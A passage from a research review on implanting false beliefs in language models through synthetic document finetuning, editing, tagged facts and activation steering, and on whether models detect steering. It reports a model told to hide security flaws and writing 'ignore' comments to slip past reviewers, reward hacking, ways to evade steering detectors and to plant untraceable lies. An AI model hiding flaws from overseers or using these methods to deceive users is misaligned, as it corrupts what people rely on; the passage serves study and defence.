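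In the tests of generality, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. SDF and prompting both did well on practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough estimates, though models used egregious claims less often in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed. Some implanted beliefs affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity gave a different estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

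For example, one question used to test the Fibonacci claim asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The edited model estimated $23.4 million and did not use the false claim. The prompted model mentioned the claim but still estimated about $23 million. The SDF model estimated $66 million. Single estimates like these vary a lot between attempts, so the gap may be partly due to chance, but a user could never trace this kind of error back to a false belief about traders.

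The judge's scores exclude ambiguous answers, so they measure the share of clear answers that matched the falsehood. For events after the knowledge cutoff, they also exclude refusals, which made up roughly 20% of the trained model's answers to open questions and 50% of the unaltered model's. Because the unaltered model already favoured many of the false versions of those events, a high score on them is weaker evidence of SDF's effect than a high score on the other classes.

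### Challenging the implant

Prompting and SDF produced different results when the researchers challenged the models about the false claims. One claim concerned the August 2022 Kansas vote on removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against, but in the false version it passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense. The prompted and edited models gave the true result, but the SDF model replied that, "according to verified information", the amendment had passed.

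The SDF model did no better when asked to find the error in a passage stating the false result. It instead questioned whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked in court, then repeated that the amendment had passed. SDF models failed this test on all but the least plausible claims.

In four-round debates with another model, SDF models usually kept to the false claim and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. The Kansas SDF model attributed the narrow margin to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the false description. The prompted model backed down and conceded that its account was "problematic". The debates may be an easier test than they sound, because the Kansas SDF model's critic attacked the logic of the story but never said that voters had rejected the amendment.

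Models also kept the false belief when real contradictions were pointed out, often by saying vaguely that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding". A simulated web search that returned the full true account substantially reduced belief in the falsehood. But an unaltered model often switched to the false account when given a search result that supported it. The evidence worked because models tend to accept detailed text they are given, whether it is true or false. A chatbot with an implanted belief might therefore correct itself by searching the web on a well-documented subject, but search results that repeated the falsehood would reinforce the belief.

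Longer reasoning had almost no effect on implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to write an exact number of tokens before answering. Each time, they told it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions. None of these methods consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible claims it usually switched to the false version.

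The researchers suggest that training in reasoning does not reward models for doubting what they already believe. They could not test very long reasoning because Qwen3-32B began to repeat itself after about 1,200 tokens. Newer models can reason usefully for far longer, and someone could train them to check their own beliefs, so this result may not last. Among open-weight models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, the larger ones believed the false claims at least as much as the smaller ones.

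### Where egregious claims fail

Egregious claims were a partial exception throughout. SDF models often asserted them when asked an open question but recognised them as false when asked to criticise a text. On the side-by-side test, which Slocum and colleagues also used, neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in these claims. In some cases, models were better at spotting the falsehood when told that a different model had written the passage than when the passage appeared to be their own.

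The researchers could partly predict how well training would implant a false claim. Before any training, they measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer compared with the true one. On most of the tests, this accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility predicted success less well. Anyone planning to spread a lie could also compare these probabilities and choose a version of the story that the model already partly accepts.

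A model trained on a conspiracy theory that denies well-known history is likely to be as inconsistent about it as about the false law of gravity, so it may repeat the theory in one conversation and refute it in the next. It can still mislead people, since few users ask a chatbot to criticise its last answer.

### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something untrue. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. In a third, it labelled the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

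When the researchers asked the models whether such a document was trustworthy, the models pointed to the notice and said it was not. They either did not apply this ability during training or absorbed the claim despite it. A likely reason is that the notice takes up only a few lines, and all the text below it is still easier to predict if the model accepts that cakes bake at 450°F.

Giving models information about SDF did not reduce their belief in the implanted claims either. The researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post by Wang and colleagues before applying SDF, and separately put the post into the prompt of models that already had implants.

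Telling the model to pretend did prevent lasting false beliefs when the researchers trained it on conversations instead of documents. The system prompt said that the facts were false and that the model had to act as if they were true. Once the researchers removed the prompt, the implanted belief was gone. They think the model had learned to play a role and that its ordinary way of answering had not changed. Placing the same instruction at the top of documents weakened the implants but did not prevent them all.

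Because labelling a document as false does little to stop a model from believing it, it is harder to infer intent from a model's false belief. A company could train a model on an archive of old propaganda, label every item correctly, and still have the model believe some of it. Someone who wanted to spread a lie could also publish the training documents with a prominent warning and have nearly the same effect. The result probably doesn't extend to all writing about false claims, because these documents still assert the claim below the warning, whereas a fact-check argues against it throughout.

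### One model that accepts any fact

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model on tagged documents. Much of the improvement came from the first 100 facts, after which Qwen3-8B acted on a new fact without citing the tag 65% of the time. The rate then grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts, reaching 86% with ten thousand.

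The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the method look better than it is. The researchers also tried false claims from two public datasets, including Cohen and colleagues' ripple-effect edits. On these claims, the rate rose from about 16% after 100 training facts to about 60% after 4,000.

The beliefs were also easier to dislodge than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, a user asks the model whether it is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model still held the false fact after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original Qwen3-8B. Models that were each trained on a single fact kept the false belief more often.

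Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The share that held out rose to 55%, but they point out that the training may only have taught the model not to mention where the fact came from.

Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained without this extra stage, was less convincing. It went along with new facts about 90% of the time, but usually by openly following the tag. It did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of answers. Better methods may change that, which would be serious for open-weight models because whoever ran one could give it a new belief for each conversation by editing a line that users normally never see.

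### Side effects

SDF can make a model bring up its implanted belief unprompted. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous support from the regulator's advisers. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. So many of the training texts concern the same subject that the model learns to raise it even where it isn't relevant, and this bias can also be detected in the model's activations on unrelated text.

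The tag and the ordinary web pages described earlier are meant to prevent this. The model is not trained to predict the tag itself, so it learns to raise the subject only when it sees the tag. These measures greatly reduced the unwanted mentions, though the trained models still made somewhat more of them than the original model did. The measures also nearly eliminated the models' ability to identify the falsehood when someone told them they had been trained on one and asked what it was.

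Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs worked better, because it often named the implanted claim in reply. The documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the model had apparently learned to associate the claim with surprise. More careful writing would remove that clue, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it.

Training a model on confident accounts of things that never happened can also make it worse in general at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of each answer. Some were real, such as the mineral olivine. The researchers had made up others, such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", so the models could never have seen them. The figures for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on one false fact.

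| Model | Average probability that an invented thing is real | Average probability that a real thing is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary SDF, one fact per model | 34.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained to accept any fact in its tag | 11.6% | 95.8% |

The ordinary SDF models became more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real, but no more likely to treat real things as fake. The effect was much smaller for famous fictions such as Hogwarts, where the rate rose from 0.2% to 6.3%. The model trained to accept tagged facts probably did better because its training also included ordinary untagged questions, answered as the original model would have.

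Standard tests can miss this damage. The same researchers found no loss in any of the models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that general abilities were roughly unchanged after training on the false weapon and drug instructions, although a score for refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

### Acting as if a claim were true

All of these tests measure what a model says and does, and a model can act on a claim just because it was asked to. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes an experiment in which a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that the honey claim was true. The prompted model scored 100% on all four of the original tests, well above the model trained on documents. Adding a warning that it had just learned something false barely changed the result.

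Slocum and colleagues tried the same thing and got a different result. The model they instructed to pretend scored well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the SDF model kept affirming the false claims. The two experiments used different claims and wording, either of which could explain the disagreement. This suggests that the results of a test for pretending may depend heavily on the wording of the instruction to pretend.

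A more promising test uses questions where the false belief could hurt someone. Chatbots learn to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe the falsehood should abandon it in these cases. The Alignment Forum post describes a test of this kind, with training documents claiming that bleach is an effective sports drink and questions from users who were about to drink it undiluted. The result was hard to interpret, partly because the implanted belief seems to have been weak. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test with several claims. The pretending model abandoned the falsehood much more often than the SDF model did when the claim was subtle or concerned an event before the knowledge cutoff.

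That is the best behavioural evidence that SDF does more than teach a role, but it isn't conclusive, because evidently not every model keeps the goal of avoiding harm while playing a role. The post also describes DeepSeek's R1 giving harmful answers inside a scenario even though the prompt had labelled the scenario as fiction.

The claim about ignored code comments shows most plainly that a model can act on a claim without believing it. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim in a model, then told the model in a system prompt to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes wrote "ignore" comments above its code, as though it expected human reviewers to skip what followed. Yet when it saw the true and false descriptions side by side, it almost never chose the false one. Putting the claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it had the same effect.

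An auditor has more reason than a user to care whether a model believes a false claim or is merely complying, because a complying model may give the true answer during the audit and the false one afterwards. The difference matters little to a user who asks about vaccines and gets a false answer either way.

A model can also pass the behavioural tests for a belief without that belief shaping what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) as acceptable. The models then described it favourably and approved of their own hacks. Next, the researchers rewarded the models for hacking. This should have been harmless if the models had fully absorbed the documents, but they began to misbehave broadly, as models often do when they learn to cheat. Telling the models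 during this later training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF is good at adding new associations but unreliable at overriding old ones, which fits its record with egregious claims.

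## Experiments that steer a model while it runs, and whether it notices

Knowledge editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights. Steering leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations while the model runs, so a chatbot's operator could give it a different outlook from one conversation to the next. Steering can change a model's tone and subject matter, but there is much less evidence that it can make a model believe a particular false claim.

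### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as conspiratorial and sober comments on the news. The operator runs the model on every text and records its activation at one layer, often at the last token. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

When the model answers a new question, software adds a scaled copy of v to the residual stream at that layer:

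h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation that the model computed, h′ is the one that later layers receive, and α sets the strength.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two conspiratorial texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two sober texts give (0, 3) and (2, 3), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, −1). With α = 1, it moves the average sober activation onto the conspiratorial average. With α = 4, it moves it to (13, −1), far from every activation in either set. Later layers were not trained on such inputs, which is probably why strong steering tends to produce gibberish.

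The vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets. If the conspiratorial texts are also angrier and mention governments more often, the vector will also push the model to write more angrily and mention governments more often.

A vector can also represent a single word. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) recorded activations on prompts such as "Tell me about London" and subtracted the average for 152 everyday words. They added the result to the model's activations about two thirds of the way through its layers. This pushes the model towards London as a topic, but the vector contains no claim about London.

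### A direction for "true"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models have a general representation of truth, using simple statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find which activations mattered, they copied activations one at a time from a run on a true sentence about Toronto into a run on the false one about Chicago. Some of the copies that moved the model's answer towards "true" came from the end of the sentence, where the model seems to store a summary of the statement. They then subtracted the average activation there for false statements from the average for true ones.

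To test this vector, they showed the model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" (FALSE), and asked it to label a new one. They added the vector when the new statement was false and subtracted it when it was true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

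A vector built from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true, and 0.97 for making it treat true statements as false. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.81 and 0.95. The vector came from geography but also worked on Spanish vocabulary, so it must capture something fairly general.

The vector may capture more than truth. Marks and Tegmark built another vector from text that made no factual claims, by contrasting likely endings with unlikely ones, and it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the smaller model. True statements about Spanish vocabulary are also much more probable as text than false ones, so part of the effect may come from making a statement seem plausible. Marks and Tegmark also point out that tests using such simple statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

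The bigger problem for implanting a false belief is that the vector isn't specific to any claim. It changes the model's verdict on any statement it is applied to. To make a model accept "Vaccines contain microchips" and nothing else, an operator would have to apply the vector only where that sentence appeared. The experiment also measured only TRUE and FALSE labels, and did not check whether the model would mention microchips itself or draw conclusions from them.

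### Conspiratorial text from Gemma-2-9B

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered two of Google's Gemma models towards nine targets, including anger, weddings, French and conspiracy theories. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features, drawn here from a list of 16,384. People can often give each feature a readable label.

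The researchers computed the difference of averages on these features instead of on the raw activations. They threw out features that were active on too many texts, kept the strongest of the rest, and calculated a steering vector that should produce those features. They added this vector at layer 12, at every token.

The steered model then wrote 100 continuations of the words "I think", each 33 tokens long. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how conspiratorial and how coherent each continuation was, and the researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a score. On Gemma-2-9B, the new method's average score for conspiracy was 0.413, and the plain difference of averages did just as well, at 0.420. A score of 0.41 could come from about 0.64 on each rating, which would mean the text was fairly coherent and fairly conspiratorial.

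Stronger steering also damages the model. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, scores on tests of general knowledge stayed near normal up to a strength of about 50, then fell sharply between 50 and 150. (Soo and colleagues first scaled every vector to length one, so these strengths are not comparable with α in the example above.)

### Changing the tone and changing a belief

Steering a model to continue "I think" with talk of a cover-up changes its tone and topic, but may not change what it believes about any event. Soo and colleagues did not ask the steered model about specific events, so it might write about hidden elites and still describe the Berlin Wall correctly.

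A small part of Rivera and Africa's study comes closest to testing specific false claims. They took 150 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and built a steering vector for the wrong answer. Five ordinary open-weight models gave the targeted wrong answer 14 to 33% of the time, averaged over six steering strengths. At the highest strength, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. By comparison, ROME's edits succeeded more than half the time even under Yang and colleagues' strict grading, though on different questions.

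Even the successes are hard to interpret. Steering towards a word makes that word more likely wherever it could fit, so a model asked where someone was born might answer "London" without representing anything new about that person. Researchers could test for this by asking related questions, arguing with the steered model, or giving it a task that depends on the false fact, as Slocum and colleagues did with their implants. None of the steering studies described here ran such tests, so the only direct evidence that steering implants a specific false belief is a modest rate of wrong answers to quiz questions.

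### Steering as a change in prior odds

Why would adding a vector change what a model appears to believe? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first posted in November 2025, borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian reasoner starts with prior odds on a hypothesis and updates them as evidence arrives. On this account, steering changes the model's prior odds on a concept, while examples in the prompt supply evidence for it. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects simply add up:

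log odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

- b is the model's log prior odds on the concept without steering.
- α is the steering strength, and a is how much the vector moves the odds per unit of strength.
- N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ is the weight they carry.
- k is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Say a model starts with log odds of −6, which is a probability of about one in 400. Steering that adds 4 brings it to −2, or 12%. Examples that add 3 bring the unsteered model to −3, or about 5%. With both, it reaches +1, or 73%. A vector that seems to do little in an empty conversation could therefore have a large effect once a user pastes in a few texts that support the same belief.

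The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They showed the model up to 128 examples of questions answered in character, then asked whether it would say various statements. They fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.98. The formula also predicted fairly precisely how many examples it would take for the model to switch to answering in character.

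The formula works only over a limited range of strengths, and in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. More importantly for implants, the researchers define a "belief" as the degree to which a model acts as if a persona or task applies. They tested one task without personas, labelling the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped, but no false claims about the world.

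If the account does extend to such claims, enough contrary evidence in a conversation should outweigh the steering, because both contribute to the same sum. It would be worth testing the prediction that steered beliefs are easier to argue away than beliefs implanted by SDF, which usually survived four rounds of debate.

### Why steering leaves no trace in the weights

Steering doesn't change the weights, so later layers receive the ordinary h again once the software stops adding αv. If a company published a model's weights and steered the copy on its own servers, the two weights files would match exactly. To detect the steering, an outsider would have to inspect the software that runs the model, or notice that the service and the downloaded model give different answers.

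Steering can still affect a model after the vector is removed, within the same conversation. Models store some intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them for later ones to save computation. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked a question, and the stored results still influenced the answer. A new conversation would start without those stored results.

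An operator can also make steering permanent by saving the vector in the weights file as a constant that the layer always adds. This changes the weights, so comparing the file with the original would reveal it. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, trained a constant of this kind for a different purpose.

### Asking a model whether someone is steering it

A model may be able to detect steering that outsiders can't see. Lindsey (2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In some trials, he was steering the model with a vector for a particular word as he asked.

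At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without steering, none of the standard Claude models reported an injection. In one example, Lindsey used a vector built from text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards agreeing.

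But Lindsey had told the model what to look for. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that Opus 4.1 was aware of the injection. This lower figure is more relevant to the case of a company secretly steering its chatbot, because the company would be unlikely to explain the procedure to the chatbot first.

Other researchers then ran similar tests on open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 words on two of the largest. Macar and colleagues looked for the internal mechanism in Gemma3-27B, and Rivera and Africa trained models to do the task.

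| Study | Model and conditions | Reports an injection when steered | Reports one when not steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | about 20%, and names the word | 0 of 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
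| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same model, after reading about introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | The same model, with refusals disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Lindsey counted a success only if the model also named the word, Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" instead of counting answers. Some of the zeros also come from few trials. A model that raised a false alarm 5% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of raising none in 30 trials.

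The wording of the prompt strongly affects detection. The text about introspection raised the Qwen model's detection from almost nothing to 40%, but a similar text lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. The model's final answer may also understate what it detected. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted activations from late layers of the Qwen model directly into words, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in steered runs, then dropped in the last two or three layers.

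Macar and colleagues partly explain this drop. They found features in Gemma3-27B, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no" by default. A very large number of other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates. Resetting the most important gates to their unsteered levels cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Later stages of training seem to create this mechanism. Before those stages, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B first became able to detect injections when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet the same stages teach models to deny having thoughts, which may be why disabling refusals raised detection so much. The constant vector that Macar and colleagues trained raised detection by 75 percentage points on new words,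 with no false alarms.

### Training models to notice

Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report when they were being steered. They used 500 words for training and 121 other words for testing. Before training, the models detected steering between 0 and 8% of the time. Afterwards the rate ranged from 43% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named the right word 71% of the time. None of the seven models reported steering when they were not being steered.

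The trained models mostly recognise vectors that point in a similar direction to the ones they trained on. Gemma 2 9B caught 89% of vectors built by subtracting averages, but only 1 to 3% of those built with two other statistical methods, even at the same length. Someone who knew how the detector worked could evade it by switching methods, provided the new vectors still steered the model as intended.

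The training also cut Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics problems from 83% to 13%. Applying the fine-tuning at 90% of its strength kept detection intact but raised the score only to 33%. A model this impaired might work as a monitor, but few people would want to use it as a chatbot.

Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. On the 150 factual questions, all five models tested gave the targeted wrong answer more often after the training. Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Rivera and Africa think the model's report draws on a signal that doesn't correct the rest of its processing.

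Models occasionally correct themselves without being asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering continued. Smaller models did so less often. But a false answer to the user's question is still on topic, so it might not trigger this correction.

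### Would noticing an injection reveal a false belief?

The models in these experiments probably don't detect the steering itself, because they seem to notice mainly that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that earlier tests lacked. They left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought.

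The researchers then let the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no interference. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models have no access to their own states, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. But an untrained model that reports an injected thought may just be reacting to a strange prompt.

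Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar confusion. In some trials they told the Qwen model, wrongly, that someone might have fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. It did about as well as when they correctly described the steering. This does not show whether the model can detect implants in its weights, because the researchers only steered it and did not test it on real fine-tuning.

Models are also poor at identifying what they have detected. The two models Lederman and Mahowald tested named the right word in at most about 14% of steered trials. Three quarters of the wrong words Qwen3-235B named were "apple". Under one of the better settings for detection, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, and then guess.

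Some evidence points the other way. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model a list of nine concepts, its probabilities usually favoured the right one for several of them, including "programming" and "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Rivera and Africa's best models could name most of the injected words.

Yet even a perfect concept detector could not identify false beliefs, because a concept such as "vaccine" is neither true nor false. If a model correctly reported an injected thought about vaccines, that would not reveal whether the operator was steering it towards a lie about microchips or towards standard medical advice. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about self-correction, which could interfere with steering that makes a model safer as easily as with steering that misleads it.

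A false belief in the weights is even harder to detect this way. Steering disturbs activations the model would otherwise compute normally, and the evidence carriers seem to respond to that disturbance. Fine-tuning changes the weights that compute the activations, so there may be no disturbance to detect. Models trained on false documents generally kept asserting the false claim even when researchers told them that their training had included something untrue.

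## Conspiracy beliefs: questionnaires for models and experiments with people

Most of the experiments so far implanted one claim and tested the model on that claim or its consequences. Implanting a conspiracy theory may have wider effects, because people who believe one tend to believe others. If language models have learned this pattern from human writing, training a model to call the Berlin Wall a hoax could also change its answers about vaccines or the moon landing.

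### How a conspiracy theory differs from a false fact

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) defines a conspiracy theory as a claim that two or more actors secretly worked together to achieve something of public interest. Some of these claims are true, as with Watergate. The edit "Vaccines contain microchips" doesn't explain why doctors deny it, as even a false conspiracy theory would.

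*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) labels extracts from conspiracy articles with six traits from a handbook by cognitive scientists. One trait is immunity to evidence, as when a writer in the paper's example treats every new study of vaccine safety as a sign that the plot goes deeper. Believers also assume evil motives, distrust every official account, see themselves as persecuted heroes and read meaning into chance events. They also tolerate contradictions, such as believing both that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her death. A model that contradicts itself about a conspiracy theory may therefore sound much like a human believer.

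It is well documented that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, compared a general score for conspiracy thinking with belief in 33 specific theories. The correlations averaged 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* reports that belief in any one of eleven theories about the pandemic was correlated with belief in the others, and that a single underlying factor fitted the pattern well. The interviews in *Beyond “Monologicality”?*, however, suggest that only some believers fit everything into one system.

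The effect of implanting one conspiracy theory may depend on why such beliefs go together. According to research described in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), accepting one theory makes others more believable, because it seems to prove that such plots happen. If that's right, and if models work similarly, implanting one theory should bring others with it. *Connecting the dots* examines a different explanation, that people who see patterns in random events are drawn to many such beliefs at once. In that case the beliefs share a cause, and implanting one would leave that cause unchanged.

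### Giving models a survey designed for people

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave psychologists' survey questions to four open-weight models. These were Gemma 3 27B, a copy of it with the safeguards removed, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers merged four existing questionnaires into 126 statements and sorted them into five clusters:

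- nothing happens by coincidence
- secret groups hold power
- scientists and their technology deserve no trust
- the authorities hide the truth from the public
- aliens and UFOs are real

The models rated each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). With no other instructions, they averaged 3.8 on hidden truths, 3.4 on coincidences and 2.2 on aliens. Scores on the other two clusters were neutral or lower. Qwen was the most sceptical, and the Gemma copy without safeguards agreed more than the others.

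A score of 3.8 is less worrying than it sounds, given the content of the statements. Corso and colleagues compared models' answers to five of them with the answers of people surveyed by Bruder and colleagues, converted to the same scale.

| Statement, paraphrased | Cluster | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many very important events | Hidden truth | 4.10 | 3.9 |
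| Politicians usually hide their real motives | Hidden truth | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | Secret power | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | Secret power | 3.62 | 3.0 |
| Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities | No coincidences | 2.88 | 3.8 |

Many sensible people think that politicians hide their motives. The last row is the only one where the models' answers sounded clearly more conspiratorial than the people's.

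The researchers then tested whether agreement with one cluster would spread to the rest. They listed statements from one cluster in the system prompt as a person's beliefs, then asked the model to predict how that person would respond to statements from each cluster. Average scores on all five clusters rose above 4.5, including the one on aliens. Scores on two control sets, one of oddball questions and one about open-minded thinking, barely changed. The open-mindedness score rose slightly, although people who think conspiratorially tend to score lower on it.

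So prompting a model with one part of a conspiratorial outlook did produce the others, but Corso and colleagues changed no weights and asked for a prediction about somebody else. A psychologist who knew the survey research would also predict high scores for this person, without sharing the beliefs. The prompt also contained a list of sweeping statements, such as that someone misleads the public to hide great evil. Anyone who accepts those statements already has the outlook, whereas an implanted claim about one event supplies much less of it.

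The same problem affects the baseline scores. The researchers told the model to "predict an answer" without saying whose, so 3.8 may be a guess about a typical respondent. When they added details such as age and income, the answers moved towards the middle of the scale. The models also predicted more conspiratorial answers for older people, while the research that Corso and colleagues cite finds that older people are less conspiratorial or that age has no effect. That looks more like a stereotype about other people than the model's own opinion.

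### What a questionnaire can show about a model

A questionnaire is most useful for comparison. If researchers ask a model the same questions before and after an intervention, a change in the scores shows that the intervention affected its answers, but not that the model has acquired a new outlook.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each fine-tuned on about a hundred examples. One was trained to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, both changed in similar ways, with no clear lean in either direction. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9.

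When Terry asked the southern model to explain its score of 1, some answers gave reasons for the score, but one read "Marriage equality is a basic human right" and another gave 9 as the correct score. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken this for a change in political views.

Models' descriptions of themselves can also be poor guides to their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with human ratings of how the models behaved, on traits such as caution and wordiness. The average correlation was 0.09. Human raters and an AI judge agreed with each other much better, at 0.51, so unreliable ratings probably don't explain the gap. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*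 (2026) points out that answers and behaviour can also match simply because the questionnaire is still in the conversation when the model acts, so a tester should check the behaviour in a new conversation.

A model could reject a conspiracy theory in a survey and still polish an article promoting it, so what it will help write is also relevant. Bates and colleagues asked six models to make misinformation sound like journalism. The models complied more readily when the text was conspiratorial than when it was a false claim from a fact-checking dataset.

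Challenging a model's answer reveals more than asking it for a rating. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They presented one of the figure's outdated beliefs as the model's own answer, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. Even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time, although it played the part convincingly. It often conceded the point while staying in character. A model conditioned by a prompt, as in the conspiracy survey, could give way just as easily.

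### Does training on one subject change answers about others?

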